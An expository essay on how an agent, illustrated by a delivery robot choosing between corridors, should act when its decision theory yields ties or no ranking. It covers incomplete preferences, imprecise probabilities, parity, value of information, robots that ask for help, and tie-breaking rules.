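# How an agent should choose when its decision theory cannot rank two options

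## How an agent ranks actions and how its model can fail to

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what the agent believes and values. The agent is usually a person but can be anything that deliberates and acts. Most of the theory deals with cases in which one action comes out best. Sometimes, though, two actions rank exactly equal, or the theory gives no ranking of them at all, and the agent still has to do something. Philosophers, economists and researchers on automated planning have proposed different rules for such cases. Which rule makes sense depends heavily on why the ranking is missing, and the reason usually lies in one part of the agent's model.

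### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual description of a decision comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out in detail. In this description, outcomes are the good or bad things that may happen, and states are features of the world that the agent cannot control and may be unsure about. An act fixes one outcome for each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are being dry and unencumbered, dry but encumbered, or wet.

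Now take a delivery robot that must carry a parcel across a building. Corridor A is the short way, but something may be blocking it. Corridor B is longer and always open. The robot has a number, a utility, for how good each outcome would be:

| | A is clear | A is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Take corridor A | 10 | 0 |
| Take corridor B | 8 | 8 |

The robot cannot tell in advance which column it is in. Under expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty, it should multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and add up the results:

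$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an act, $s$ runs over the states, $P(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the outcome of $a$ in $s$. The agent should take the act with the highest expected utility. Let $p$ be the probability that A is clear. Then $EU(A)=10p+0(1-p)=10p$, while $EU(B)=8$ whatever $p$ is. Corridor A is better at $p=0.9$, by 9 to 8, and corridor B is better at $p=0.7$, by 8 to 7. At $p=0.8$ the robot faces an exact tie, since both corridors have an expected utility of 8.

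The tie reflects how utilities are defined. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured the value of a middling outcome by finding the lottery between a better and a worse outcome that the agent would consider equally good. If a quick delivery has utility 10 and a failed one has utility 0, giving a slow delivery utility 8 means that the agent considers a certain slow delivery exactly as good as an 80% chance of a quick one and a 20% chance of failure. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 changes 10, 8 and 0 to 41, 33 and 1, but the corridors still tie at $p=0.8$.

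### Preference, indifference and incompleteness

These numbers summarise something more basic, the agent's preferences. Decision theorists start from weak preference, written $A\succsim B$, which means that the agent takes A to be at least as good as B. For any two options there are then these possibilities:

- The agent strictly prefers A if $A\succsim B$ holds and $B\succsim A$ does not (and the same the other way round for B).
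- The agent is indifferent if both hold. This is the exact tie.
- The options are incomparable for the agent if neither holds.

An agent's preferences are complete if the last case never arises, and incomplete if it does.

Completeness is one of four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences over lotteries. Another is transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Independence requires that when two lotteries share a chance of the same outcome, the shared part does not affect which lottery is better. One can represent an agent as maximising expected utility on a single scale if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions.

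If an agent has incomplete preferences, no assignment of one number to each outcome can represent them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain why in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the numbers cannot show that two outcomes are incomparable. Without such numbers, the agent has no expected utility to calculate and gets no advice from the orthodox theory. Economists have long known about this gap. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness.

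Whether rationality requires completeness depends on what a preference is. Economists who work with "revealed preference" treat it as a disposition to choose. On that definition completeness is automatic, because the robot has to go down one corridor or the other, and whichever it takes counts as weakly preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better. Such a judgement explains a choice, and an agent may lack one. Completeness is easy to accept for options of the same sort, such as two investment portfolios. It is much less obvious that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking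 the other conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on the difference between indifference and indecision. An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if it has determined that they are equally preferable, and undecided if it has not. The difference can also show up in behaviour, since a small improvement to one option leads an indifferent agent to prefer it but may leave an undecided agent still undecided.

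### When the probability is only a range

Suppose the robot has no figure of 0.8 to work with. It has a handful of reports from other machines, and all they support is that $p$ lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. One way to represent that state of belief is a credal set, a set of probability functions in place of a single one. A common picture is a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion, with one member here for every value of $p$ in the range. Each member works out an expected utility for corridor A, and together they produce a set of values:

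$$\{10p : 0.6\le p\le 0.9\}=[6,9]$$

Every member assigns corridor B a value of 8. Members with $p$ above 0.8 rank A first, and those with $p$ below 0.8 rank B first. Because the members disagree, the model as a whole leaves the two corridors unranked. Seamus Bradley explains in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that an agent cannot "choose the biggest" when the values are sets of numbers and those sets may overlap.

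Two options can still be ranked when their ranges of expected utility overlap. Suppose there is also a corridor C that is blocked exactly when A is, and worth 11 when clear. Its expected utility lies between 6.6 and 9.9, which overlaps most of A's range. Yet every member of the committee ranks C above A, because $11p$ is greater than $10p$ for every $p$ in the set. The end points of the two ranges don't show this, so the credal set, rather than the pair of end points, is the proper representation of the belief.

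A credal set can distinguish two states of belief that a single probability function represents in the same way. If you have tossed a coin a thousand times and about half the tosses came up heads, you have good grounds for a probability of one half. If you know nothing about the coin's bias, you might also settle on one half, because you have no reason to favour either side. With credal sets, the belief that the next toss will land heads is $\{0.5\}$ for the well-tested coin and $[0,1]$ for the unknown one.

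The robot could average over its range to get a single probability, but its choice would then depend on how it averages. Defenders of precise probabilities hold that an ideal agent would always have a single probability, and that real agents lack one only because their computing power and self-knowledge are limited. If the robot treats every value of $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9 as equally likely, the average is 0.75, which makes A worth 7.5, so it should take B. But it could equally well use the odds that A is clear, which run from 1.5 (three to two) to 9 (nine to one). If it treats every value of the odds as equally likely, the average probability is about 0.815, which makes A worth 8.15, so it should take A.

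Chandler argues more generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that nobody with a single probability function can spread belief evenly over both the values of a quantity and the values of its inverse, although the two describe the same thing. Jon Williamson, who favours precise probabilities, answers a related worry by arguing that the choice of language for a problem already encodes some of the evidence. That may be right in some cases, but it is hard to see what evidence the robot has that would favour probabilities over odds.

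### What a model can lack

*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) uses Savage's table to list what a decision maker can be unsure of: which states and consequences there are, which actions are available, which state is actual, what each action would bring about in each state, how much each consequence is worth, and which decision rule to use. Savage deals almost entirely with uncertainty about which state is actual. The robot's model can also fall short in the other respects, and the effects depend on which one.

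To fill in the table, the robot has to estimate what each delivery is worth, perhaps from travel time and battery use, and these estimates may be noisy or coarse. If it rounds to whole numbers, options with true values of 8.3 and 7.8 both appear as 8, even though the first is better. Noise can also make two equal options look like 8.1 and 7.9. Isaac Levi made a similar distinction for beliefs, between a precise belief that the agent cannot precisely introspect or report and a belief that remains indeterminate however well the agent examines it. Coarse values produce false ties, and an agent that mistakes a false tie for real equality may toss a coin when a second measurement would have found the better option.

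A different difficulty arises when the agent knows a probability only as a range. Bradley and Drechsler call this condition severe uncertainty, in which the agent has enough information for a partial or imprecise judgement but not for a precise one. They place it between ignorance and mild uncertainty, in which the agent can put a definite probability on each state. The robot may have made no error and used all its evidence, but it still needs a further rule to get from the set of expected utilities to a choice. A cautious rule selects B because of the 6, while an optimistic rule selects A because of the 9. The rule must also give sensible results over a series of choices, where an agent can do badly even if each step looks permissible. If the robot judges whole plans by their worst case, the rule it adopted to settle one unranked choice can create new ties, because several plans may share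 the same worst case.

Finally, the table may omit a state or outcome that matters. Suppose that a wet floor in corridor B can tip the robot over and ruin the parcel. Then "8 for certain" is false, and a wider range for $p$ would not help, because $p$ concerns corridor A. Savage knew that his tables suited what he called a small world, where the agent can consider every relevant possibility before acting. In a grand world, the agent must deal with some possibilities as they arise. In the extreme case, the agent is unaware of the missing state or outcome. This problem is harder to notice than the others because the calculation may produce a clear winner or a tie with no sign that anything is wrong.

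The designers could add a column for the wet floor, but they would then need a probability for it, and they may have almost no evidence to base one on. Bradley and Drechsler think that, in general, one can often convert one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe. If they are right, whether a particular robot's problem is a missing outcome or a poorly known probability depends partly on how the designers draw the table.

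### Preferences that stay incomplete when the facts are in

In each of these cases, learning more can restore a ranking. If the robot learns that A is clear, it ranks A above B, 10 to 8. If it learns that A is blocked, it ranks B above A, 8 to 0. Incomplete preferences over outcomes may remain even after the agent learns more.

In another version of the example, the robot works in a hospital and knows that both corridors are clear. Corridor A is quick, but the robot will wake patients sleeping in a ward along the way. Corridor B is slow and disturbs nobody. The hospital values both prompt deliveries and quiet nights, and there is no rate at which it would trade one for the other. A better sensor or a longer log of past trips would not help the robot rank the corridors.

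This case is also modelled with a set, here of utility functions. One function gives A 10 and B 8; another, which puts more weight on sleep, gives A 6 and B 8. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that such a set can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries, provided that the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms (and given a technical condition on the prizes). A lottery's probabilities are given, so the incompleteness cannot come from vague beliefs. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". An agent with only the first has many probability functions and one utility function, while an agent with only the second has one probability function and many utility functions. An agent can also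 have both, in which case theorists use a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function.

Some cases are hard to classify. The hospital may have a rate of exchange between speed and quiet that nobody has told the robot about. Bradley and Drechsler call uncertainty about what value to attach to an outcome normative uncertainty, and they point out that it can remain after the agent has settled every question about what is or could be the case. A robot that has not yet heard the hospital's view is uncertain in this way, but its condition is closer to a noisy estimate than to incomplete preferences, because asking the right person would resolve it. If the hospital itself has no view, asking would not produce a ranking.

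Bales and colleagues add that preferences can be incomplete because agents are finite, even when no values conflict. An agent can perform only so many computations and hold only so many things in mind, but its actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so it cannot form preferences over all of them. It will leave some pairs of outcomes unranked merely because it has never compared them, and it might well rank them after further thought. The hospital, by contrast, could think about speed and sleep for as long as it liked and still have no preference.

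## Equal, incomparable or unresolved options

To tell an exact tie from other situations in which an agent has no best option, we can improve one option slightly and check whether the agent now prefers it. Savage used this test to tell preference from indifference. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa used it to argue that two options may not be equal even when neither is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang sets out this small-improvement argument in *Hard Choices*, using a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now.

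1. Neither the pie nor the sorbet tastes better than the other.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, you could put the sorbet in place of the plain pie in premise 2, and the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet, which premise 3 denies.
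5. So neither dessert is better, and they are not equal.

Step 4 relies on the principle that equal options can replace each other in any comparison. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody states it for preferences. If you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, you should prefer X to Z. He takes this to be part of what indifference means, and it is hard to see how one could give it up. The argument must also use the same standard in every comparison. If the improvement were a five-dollar bill under the plate, for example, premise 2 would no longer be about taste.

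The delivery robot example shows both results. At $p=0.8$, the corridors tie at 8, so raising B to 8.1 makes it rank first. If $p$ instead ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, A is worth between 6 and 9. After the same improvement to B, committee members with $p$ above 0.81 still rank A first and those below 0.81 rank B first, so the corridors remain unranked. B would have to rise above 9 for every member to prefer it.

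The test can give the wrong answer. If the range ran only from 0.795 to 0.805, raising B to 8.1 would make it better on every value in the range, and the robot would look indifferent when it was not. The opposite mistake can happen if an indifferent robot rounds to whole numbers, because it would still record 8 for both corridors after the improvement and would look undecided.

The hospital robot is also insensitive to small improvements, but for a different reason. It knows that both corridors are clear. Making the quiet route ten seconds faster improves that route, but doesn't make it rank above the other if the hospital has no view on how many seconds a ward's sleep is worth. So the test can rule out a tie, but it can't show why the options are unranked.

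### Why a small improvement may settle nothing

Suppose the quiet corridor could take anywhere from an hour to barely longer than the noisy route. The noisy route is better if the corridor takes an hour, but the corridor is better if it is nearly as fast. For some times in between, neither route seems better, and making the corridor a few seconds faster or slower doesn't change that. Philosophers disagree about what is true in these cases.

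One answer is that there is an exact point at which the routes are equally good, but nobody knows where it is. On this view the argument fails at premise 1 or premise 3, because one of the options is in fact better. This is clearly the right account of a robot that doesn't know whether corridor A is clear. Chang's main objection is that some choices cannot involve ignorance, because you are the authority on how something tastes to you now, or on whether a week of severe pain is worse than a year of moderate headaches. A defender can reply that people misjudge even their own experiences by some margin. Chang answers that you can improve the pie noticeably (two dollops of cream and some cinnamon) and still not prefer it. I think most readers would grant her the point for desserts. For careers or hospital policy, she also needs a claim that is easier to doubt, namely that we can be "practically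 certain" of such comparisons, meaning sure enough to act given the stakes.

John Broome explains these cases as vagueness. There is no exact point at which the routes become equal, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap, and in the middle stretch it is indeterminate which route is better. A set of utility functions fits this view well, since each function can represent one way of making "better" precise. Chang objects that vagueness would make these choices too easy. If it is indeterminate what you should do, you may settle it however you like, yet choosing a career doesn't feel like deciding what to call a heap. A defender can reply that drawing an arbitrary line may still be hard when a lot depends on it. For example, "old enough to drive" is vague, but legislators may still agonise over the legal driving age.

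Chang proposes parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She describes the difference in value between two options by its direction and size. If one option is better, the difference favours it and is greater than zero. If they are equal, the difference favours neither and is zero. If they are on a par, the difference favours neither but is greater than zero. For example, sorbet and pie are similarly tasty, but the difference between them is larger than the difference between the sorbet and itself.

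The obvious objection to parity is that a comparison seems to have only three possible results, just as a balance can only tip left, tip right or stay level. Chang replies that this is true of weights, but that values such as pleasure or justice have qualities as well as quantities. Luke Elson argues more specifically that apparent cases of parity result from vagueness in the three ordinary comparisons. Chang would give him the same reply she gives Broome. Their dispute is hard to settle with examples, because on both views a small improvement to one option will leave the choice open.

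The remaining answer, which Joseph Raz defends, is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison holds between them. The decision theorist's definition of incomparability, that neither option is at least as good as the other, does not distinguish it from parity. Chang objects that incomparability would leave people with no rational way to choose, yet they seem to choose careers and homes rationally. On her view, a rational agent can pick between equal options but can only "plump" between incomparable ones, which is her word for making a selection outside the scope of reason.

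Raz replies that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take the pear, even though the want did not count as a reason in the comparison. Chang thinks this either counts the want twice or changes the question. A simpler defence is that a choice is rational as long as the chosen option is not worse. Chang accepts this only where "not worse" is the result of a comparison. Her requirement seems too strict for a robot that must take one of two corridors, since neither choice goes against anything it has reason to do.

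There is also a formal objection. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses small improvements as a premise and asks about gambles over two people's lives. Suppose that lives A and B are incomparable, and that A+ is slightly better than A. In one gamble, heads gives the two people A+ and A, and tails gives both of them B. In the other gamble, heads gives them A and B, and tails gives them B and A. Each person has an even chance of either sort of life in both gambles, and the A+ makes the first gamble slightly better for one of them, so it should be the better gamble. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the other gamble. This conflicts with a principle called Negative Dominance, on which a gamble can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. (A puzzle known as opaque sweetening has a similar structure.)

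The objection works equally well against parity, since it needs only that A and B are neither ranked nor equal. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a related result as a conflict between incomplete preferences of a certain structure, Negative Dominance and the independence axiom. A defender of incomparability can therefore reject Negative Dominance or independence instead of accepting complete preferences, though both principles are plausible.

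Sometimes options are unranked simply because nobody has given the agent enough information about preferences. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), which concerns a graphical notation for conditional preferences, distinguishes options left unranked because nobody has stated a preference about some feature from those left unranked because nobody has stated how the features depend on one another. A hospital may have told the robot nothing about noise, or it may have said that quicker and quieter are both better without saying which matters more. The hospital can easily fix either omission if it has a view to state.

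### What a tie in expected utility can hide

Something can still be at stake in an exact tie, because options with equal expected utility can have different outcomes. At $p=0.8$, corridors A and B tie, but A fails one time in five and B never fails. The robot would do better if it knew which state it was in.

Suppose it can look down corridor A first. Eight times in ten it finds A clear and gets 10. Otherwise it takes B and gets 8. Looking first is therefore worth

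$$0.8\times 10+0.2\times 8=9.6$$

before any cost of looking. Without looking, the best it can do is 8, so the information is worth 1.6. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula for a question with possible answers $y$:

$$\text{VoI}=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a EU(a\mid y)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

The value of information is the expected utility of the best act after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best act now. If this value is greater than the utility lost by asking, the agent should ask. Even an imperfect source can be useful: if the robot's camera is right nine times in ten whatever the state of the corridor, looking yields an expected utility of 9.28, so the information is worth 1.28.

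In the robot's choice, perfect information is worth the most at the tie, $p=0.8$, where its value is 1.6. It is worth 1.4 at $p=0.7$ and 0.8 at $p=0.9$. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the term "switch probability" for the probability at which two actions have equal utility. An agent at that point prefers neither action, so evidence in either direction can decide what it does.

The same reasoning applies when the agent is unsure how good the options themselves are. Let $D$ be the true difference in value between two options, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The options tie in expectation. An agent that picks one blindly gains nothing on average over always taking the other. An agent that knows $D$ switches whenever switching pays, and gains

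$$E[\max(D,0)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

If the robot estimates both corridors at 8 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, perfect information is worth about 0.2. The robot should therefore take an accurate measurement that uses battery power worth 0.05, but not one that uses battery power worth 0.3, however accurate it is.

If the outcomes are identical, $\sigma$ and the value of information are both zero, so a robot choosing between two identical trolleys should just take one. More generally, according to *Proactive Service Agents*, a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions.

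Apart from the time and effort of getting it, information cannot lower an agent's expected utility, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an agent with a single probability function. The proof assumes that the same actions are available before and after the question and that asking does not change what they are worth. These assumptions can fail in practice if, for example, someone parks a bed in corridor B while the robot waits for an answer.

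### Looking, waiting and asking

When the robot has only a range of probabilities, looking adds an option that may be better than both corridors whatever $p$ is. It yields $10p+8(1-p)=8+2p$, before costs:

| | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take corridor A | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Take corridor B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Look first | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Looking beats B by $2p$, which is at least 1.2, and beats A by $8-8p$, which is at least 0.8. So if the penalty for looking is less than 0.8, every member of the committee prefers looking, and the robot needs no special rule for choosing under imprecise probabilities. If the penalty is 1, every member still prefers looking to B, but those with $p$ above 0.875 prefer going straight down A. The robot then has a new unranked choice between looking and A.

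Waiting is a form of looking if news will arrive by itself, and otherwise it gains nothing. If another machine is about to come out of corridor A and report, the robot at $p=0.8$ should wait as long as the loss from the delay is less than 1.6.

The value of looking first also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose the robot can turn back from a blocked corridor and still make a late delivery worth 5. Corridor A is then worth 9 at $p=0.8$, the tie disappears, and looking first is worth only 0.6. Trying an option may be the best way to learn about it when turning back loses little, but the agent has to test first when turning back is impossible, as with a fragile parcel on a wet floor.

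An agent can also test its options in simulation. *D-World* (2026) describes a robot that tries candidate actions in several simulated copies of its surroundings, each with slightly different physical properties. If an action works in every copy, it will probably work despite the robot's uncertainty about those properties. If the results differ, the difference points to something the robot could check, perhaps with a gentle push, before it commits to a sensitive action.

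Asking a person is worth considering when that person has the missing information, but the timing matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of a long task as another way to acquire information, and cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey in which the moment of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. For the robot, a question about corridor A is worth 1.6 at the fork and nothing after the parcel has arrived.

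The hospital staff can tell the robot which route to take even if they have no set way to trade speed against quiet. Their instruction settles the choice by changing what the robot is authorised to do, not by revealing an earlier ranking.

### Machines that ask when options score alike

Many recent robot planners ask for help whenever more than one action scores well enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an influential example, KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model scores the candidate actions. The designers use a technique called conformal prediction to set a threshold from past tasks with known answers, so that the actions above it include the right one in, say, 95% of tasks. The robot acts if only one action passes the threshold and asks for help if several do.

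The guarantee can require many questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to keep wrong actions below the threshold. They tested it on 400 simulated missions in a grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, with six possible actions at each step. Before any training, the model needed help at every step. For a 95% target, it needed help at 12.7% of steps with ordinary training and 9.7% with their method. The share of missions it finished without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. On 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%. The target affected the help rate more than the training did. With their method, the model needed help at 1% of steps when the target was 85% and at 13.3% when it was 96%.

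A robot may also have no good option. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, include "none of the above" among the robot's options. Their robot arm puts a cup into one of two bins, or a block into one of two holes. It generates ten possible motions, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A second model scores the descriptions against the instruction. If only one motion passes the threshold, the arm carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements by hand.

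Before scoring, the system groups motions with the same described result and keeps one from each group at random. This avoids asking people to choose between identical outcomes, where the value of information is zero. With a target of 85%, Yuan and colleagues found that asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15% over a version that chose without calibrated scores. In the cup task, people had to intervene at a rate of 0.06, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two earlier methods, though a question counted as only one step of intervention. The success figures are based on few trials, because the test set had only 40 instructions, half of them ambiguous.

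*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by whether the robot completes the whole task, rather than by whether each action is right. This makes sense because a doubtful step early on can put the robot in a worse position later. But neither kind of threshold accounts for whether a particular answer is worth the trouble of getting it. Two actions can have similar scores whether a mistake would do no harm or ruin the parcel.

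Dong and colleagues built an agent that makes this calculation. A language model estimates the probabilities of what the user might want, simulates the answers to each possible question, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested it on guessing animals (worth 1 point), diagnosing diseases (worth 10), recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. In one set of tests that mixed animals and diseases, they varied the penalty per question. At 0.05, the agent scored 5.01 and the best tuned alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, the agent scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, the agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything would have scored 0. On average, an agent with accurate estimates should not lose points by asking, so the model's probabilities probably led it to overestimate what its questions would gain.

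The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built compares the value of asking with the value of acting, taking into account the chance that the user will later correct a mistake. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without examples of other users' preferences in its instructions, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions. In a separate question-answering test, it was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers.

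The assistant looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a later one. Its users were simulated, each with fixed preferences to discover, which real users may not have. Raskoff warns in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* that when people have incomplete preferences, the way others present the options can lead them to "drift" into one without deciding how to weigh their values. A nurse with no view on how to weigh speed against sleep might tap whichever corridor the robot lists first.

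## Picking between exactly equal options

Sometimes an agent has nothing left to ask or measure and still rates two options exactly equal. The delivery robot may need a trolley and find two identical ones side by side. It doesn't matter which it takes, but philosophers have long wondered how an agent can take either. If it acts only on reasons, and its reasons for taking each trolley are the same, nothing seems to lead it to one rather than the other.

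### Buridan's ass

In the best-known version of the puzzle, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it stays put and starves. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, but he does not discuss the case in his surviving works. He held that people choose the greater good unless ignorance or some obstacle prevents them, and that when two courses seem equal, the will can only put off the decision until circumstances change. Later writers used the ass to mock this view.

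The puzzle is much older than Buridan. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentions a man who is equally hungry and thirsty and stands between food and drink, unable to move. Aristotle used this example about balanced forces to mock a theory of why the earth stays still. The Persian philosopher al-Ghazali made it a question about choice. In his version, a man wants two similar dates but can have only one. He will surely take one of them, and al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a power to distinguish between similar things. Spinoza instead accepted that a person in perfect balance would die, and said he did not know whether to call such a person a man or an ass.

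Leibniz denied that anyone is ever perfectly balanced between two options. According to his principle of sufficient reason, nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way and not another, so a person who was perfectly balanced could never decide. Since people do decide, he supposed that perceptions too small to notice always incline them toward one option. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne 2015) quotes his claim in the *Theodicy* that "there is always a prevailing reason which prompts the will to its choice".

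### A reason to take one, but not this one

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the standard modern answer in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". The paper distinguishes choosing, which is taking an option because you prefer it to the others, from picking, which is taking one of several options without such a preference. The ass has an excellent reason to eat one of the bales, since otherwise it will starve. It has no reason to eat the left bale rather than the right, but it doesn't need such a reason, because both will feed it equally well.

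Picking isn't rare, even if no two bales are exactly alike, as Leibniz would say. Pettigrew explains why in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays. Two cans of soup may differ by a gram, but the customer either doesn't know about the difference or doesn't care. The legal scholar Sunstein adds in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking is easier than choosing and that government officials, too, sometimes do well to pick.

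This shows that picking can be rational, but it doesn't explain why the customer takes one can rather than another. Champagne considers several explanations and rejects them all. Calling the customer indifferent describes her state before she acts, not why she took this can. Bruno de Finetti held that apparently equal cases differ in some way the agent doesn't know about. Champagne replies that however precisely you weigh the cans, the problem arises once the weights match or the customer stops caring about the difference. The social theorist Jon Elster suggests that the customer may see one can more easily, but unnoticed influences could also pull equally in both directions. Elster also suggests grouping the best options together. If you like a red umbrella and a blue one equally, and both more than a raincoat, you can treat them as the single option "an umbrella", but you still have to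 pick a colour.

Champagne concludes that we should take seriously a non-rational power to pick, perhaps the will. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) gives a simpler account, in which all behaviour has causes and those causes are usually reasons. When reasons don't settle on one option, the agent falls back on a causal process that doesn't involve reasons. The customer may have taken the left-hand can because it caught her eye, even though this gave her no reason to take it. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, but it does so only if the cause makes her prefer the can. A robot that takes the first trolley on its list doesn't prefer that trolley, and it has no special power of will. So Leibniz may be right that every selection has an explanation, but wrong that the explanation must be something in the option's favour.

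Stone also distinguishes picking from following a hunch, acting on a brute desire and holding a formal lottery. He argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. You should be able to say what was better about the applicant you hired, but to explain why you took one can of soup rather than another, it is enough to say that the cans were the same and you wanted soup.

### Rules for breaking a tie

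An agent that often meets ties can decide in advance how to break them. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser noticed that shoppers do this, for example by always taking the left-hand can. Pettigrew points out that this habit is a problem for the theory of revealed preference, since a shopper who is indifferent between the cans still takes the left-hand one every week.

The robot could do the same by taking the first option on its list. This needs almost no computation, and engineers can reproduce what it did. But if two corridors tie every night, it will use the same one every night, and the people who live along that corridor will hear it each time. A lottery would spread the noise around, though the staff could no longer predict where the robot would be. (Some people also think that a fair lottery has moral value when lives are at stake.)

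Another rule is to stay on the current course. Suppose the robot is already in corridor A and its estimates for the two corridors fluctuate slightly around 8. Without this rule, it might turn round every few seconds. But if turning round uses time or power, the corridors are no longer tied, and the robot has an ordinary reason to carry on.

The robot could also break ties by some other criterion, such as battery use. But if saving power is worth anything, the designers should already have included it in the utilities. They could instead tell the robot to consider power only when everything else is equal. The robot would then have fewer ties, but its preferences would violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose one delivery is worth 10 and two others are worth 8, one using little power and the other a lot. The low-power delivery ranks in the middle, so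 continuity requires some lottery between the other two to be exactly as good. But a lottery with any chance of the 10, however small, has an expected utility above 8 and beats the low-power delivery, while a lottery with no chance of the 10 loses to it.

Some rules that look like tie-breaks apply when the evidence is balanced but the options are not equally good. Ullmann-Margalit analysed the presumption of innocence as a decision, made in advance, to acquit in such cases. This rule stops judges from deciding arbitrarily or with prejudice, and it reflects most people's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

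Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe classifiers in which several neural networks vote on questions such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is split evenly, the program may check which animal was more common in the training data, how confident each network was, or which known photograph is most similar. These methods are not pure tie-breaks, because they use evidence that the vote count left out and may show that one answer was more likely all along. If they fail, the program can use a pure tie-break, either taking the answer of the network with the lowest index number, which gives the same result every time, or drawing a random number, which does not.

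### Why the rule usually makes no difference

Under expected utility theory, every way of breaking an exact tie is equally good. Suppose that options $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are tied at the top, each with expected utility $v$. A lottery selects option $a_i$ with probability $q_i$, where the $q_i$ add up to 1, and the draw is independent of the state. Its expected utility is

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_i q_i\,u(a_i,s)=\sum_i q_i\sum_s P(s)\,u(a_i,s)=\sum_i q_i\,v=v$$

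A fixed rule such as "take the first on the list" is the case where one of the $q_i$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so it has the same value. At $p=0.8$, the robot's two corridors tie at 8. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it has a 40% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of 0, which averages to 8. The lottery must include only tied options. If it gives a 10% chance to a third corridor worth 7, its value falls to 7.9.

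The proof also assumes that making the draw doesn't lower the agent's payoff and that the result is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If the coin landed heads more often when corridor A was clear, it would give the agent information about the corridor, and following it would be worth more than 8. The argument applies only to agents with a single probability function, since randomising can have other effects when an agent has only a range of probabilities.

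### An agent that dislikes risk

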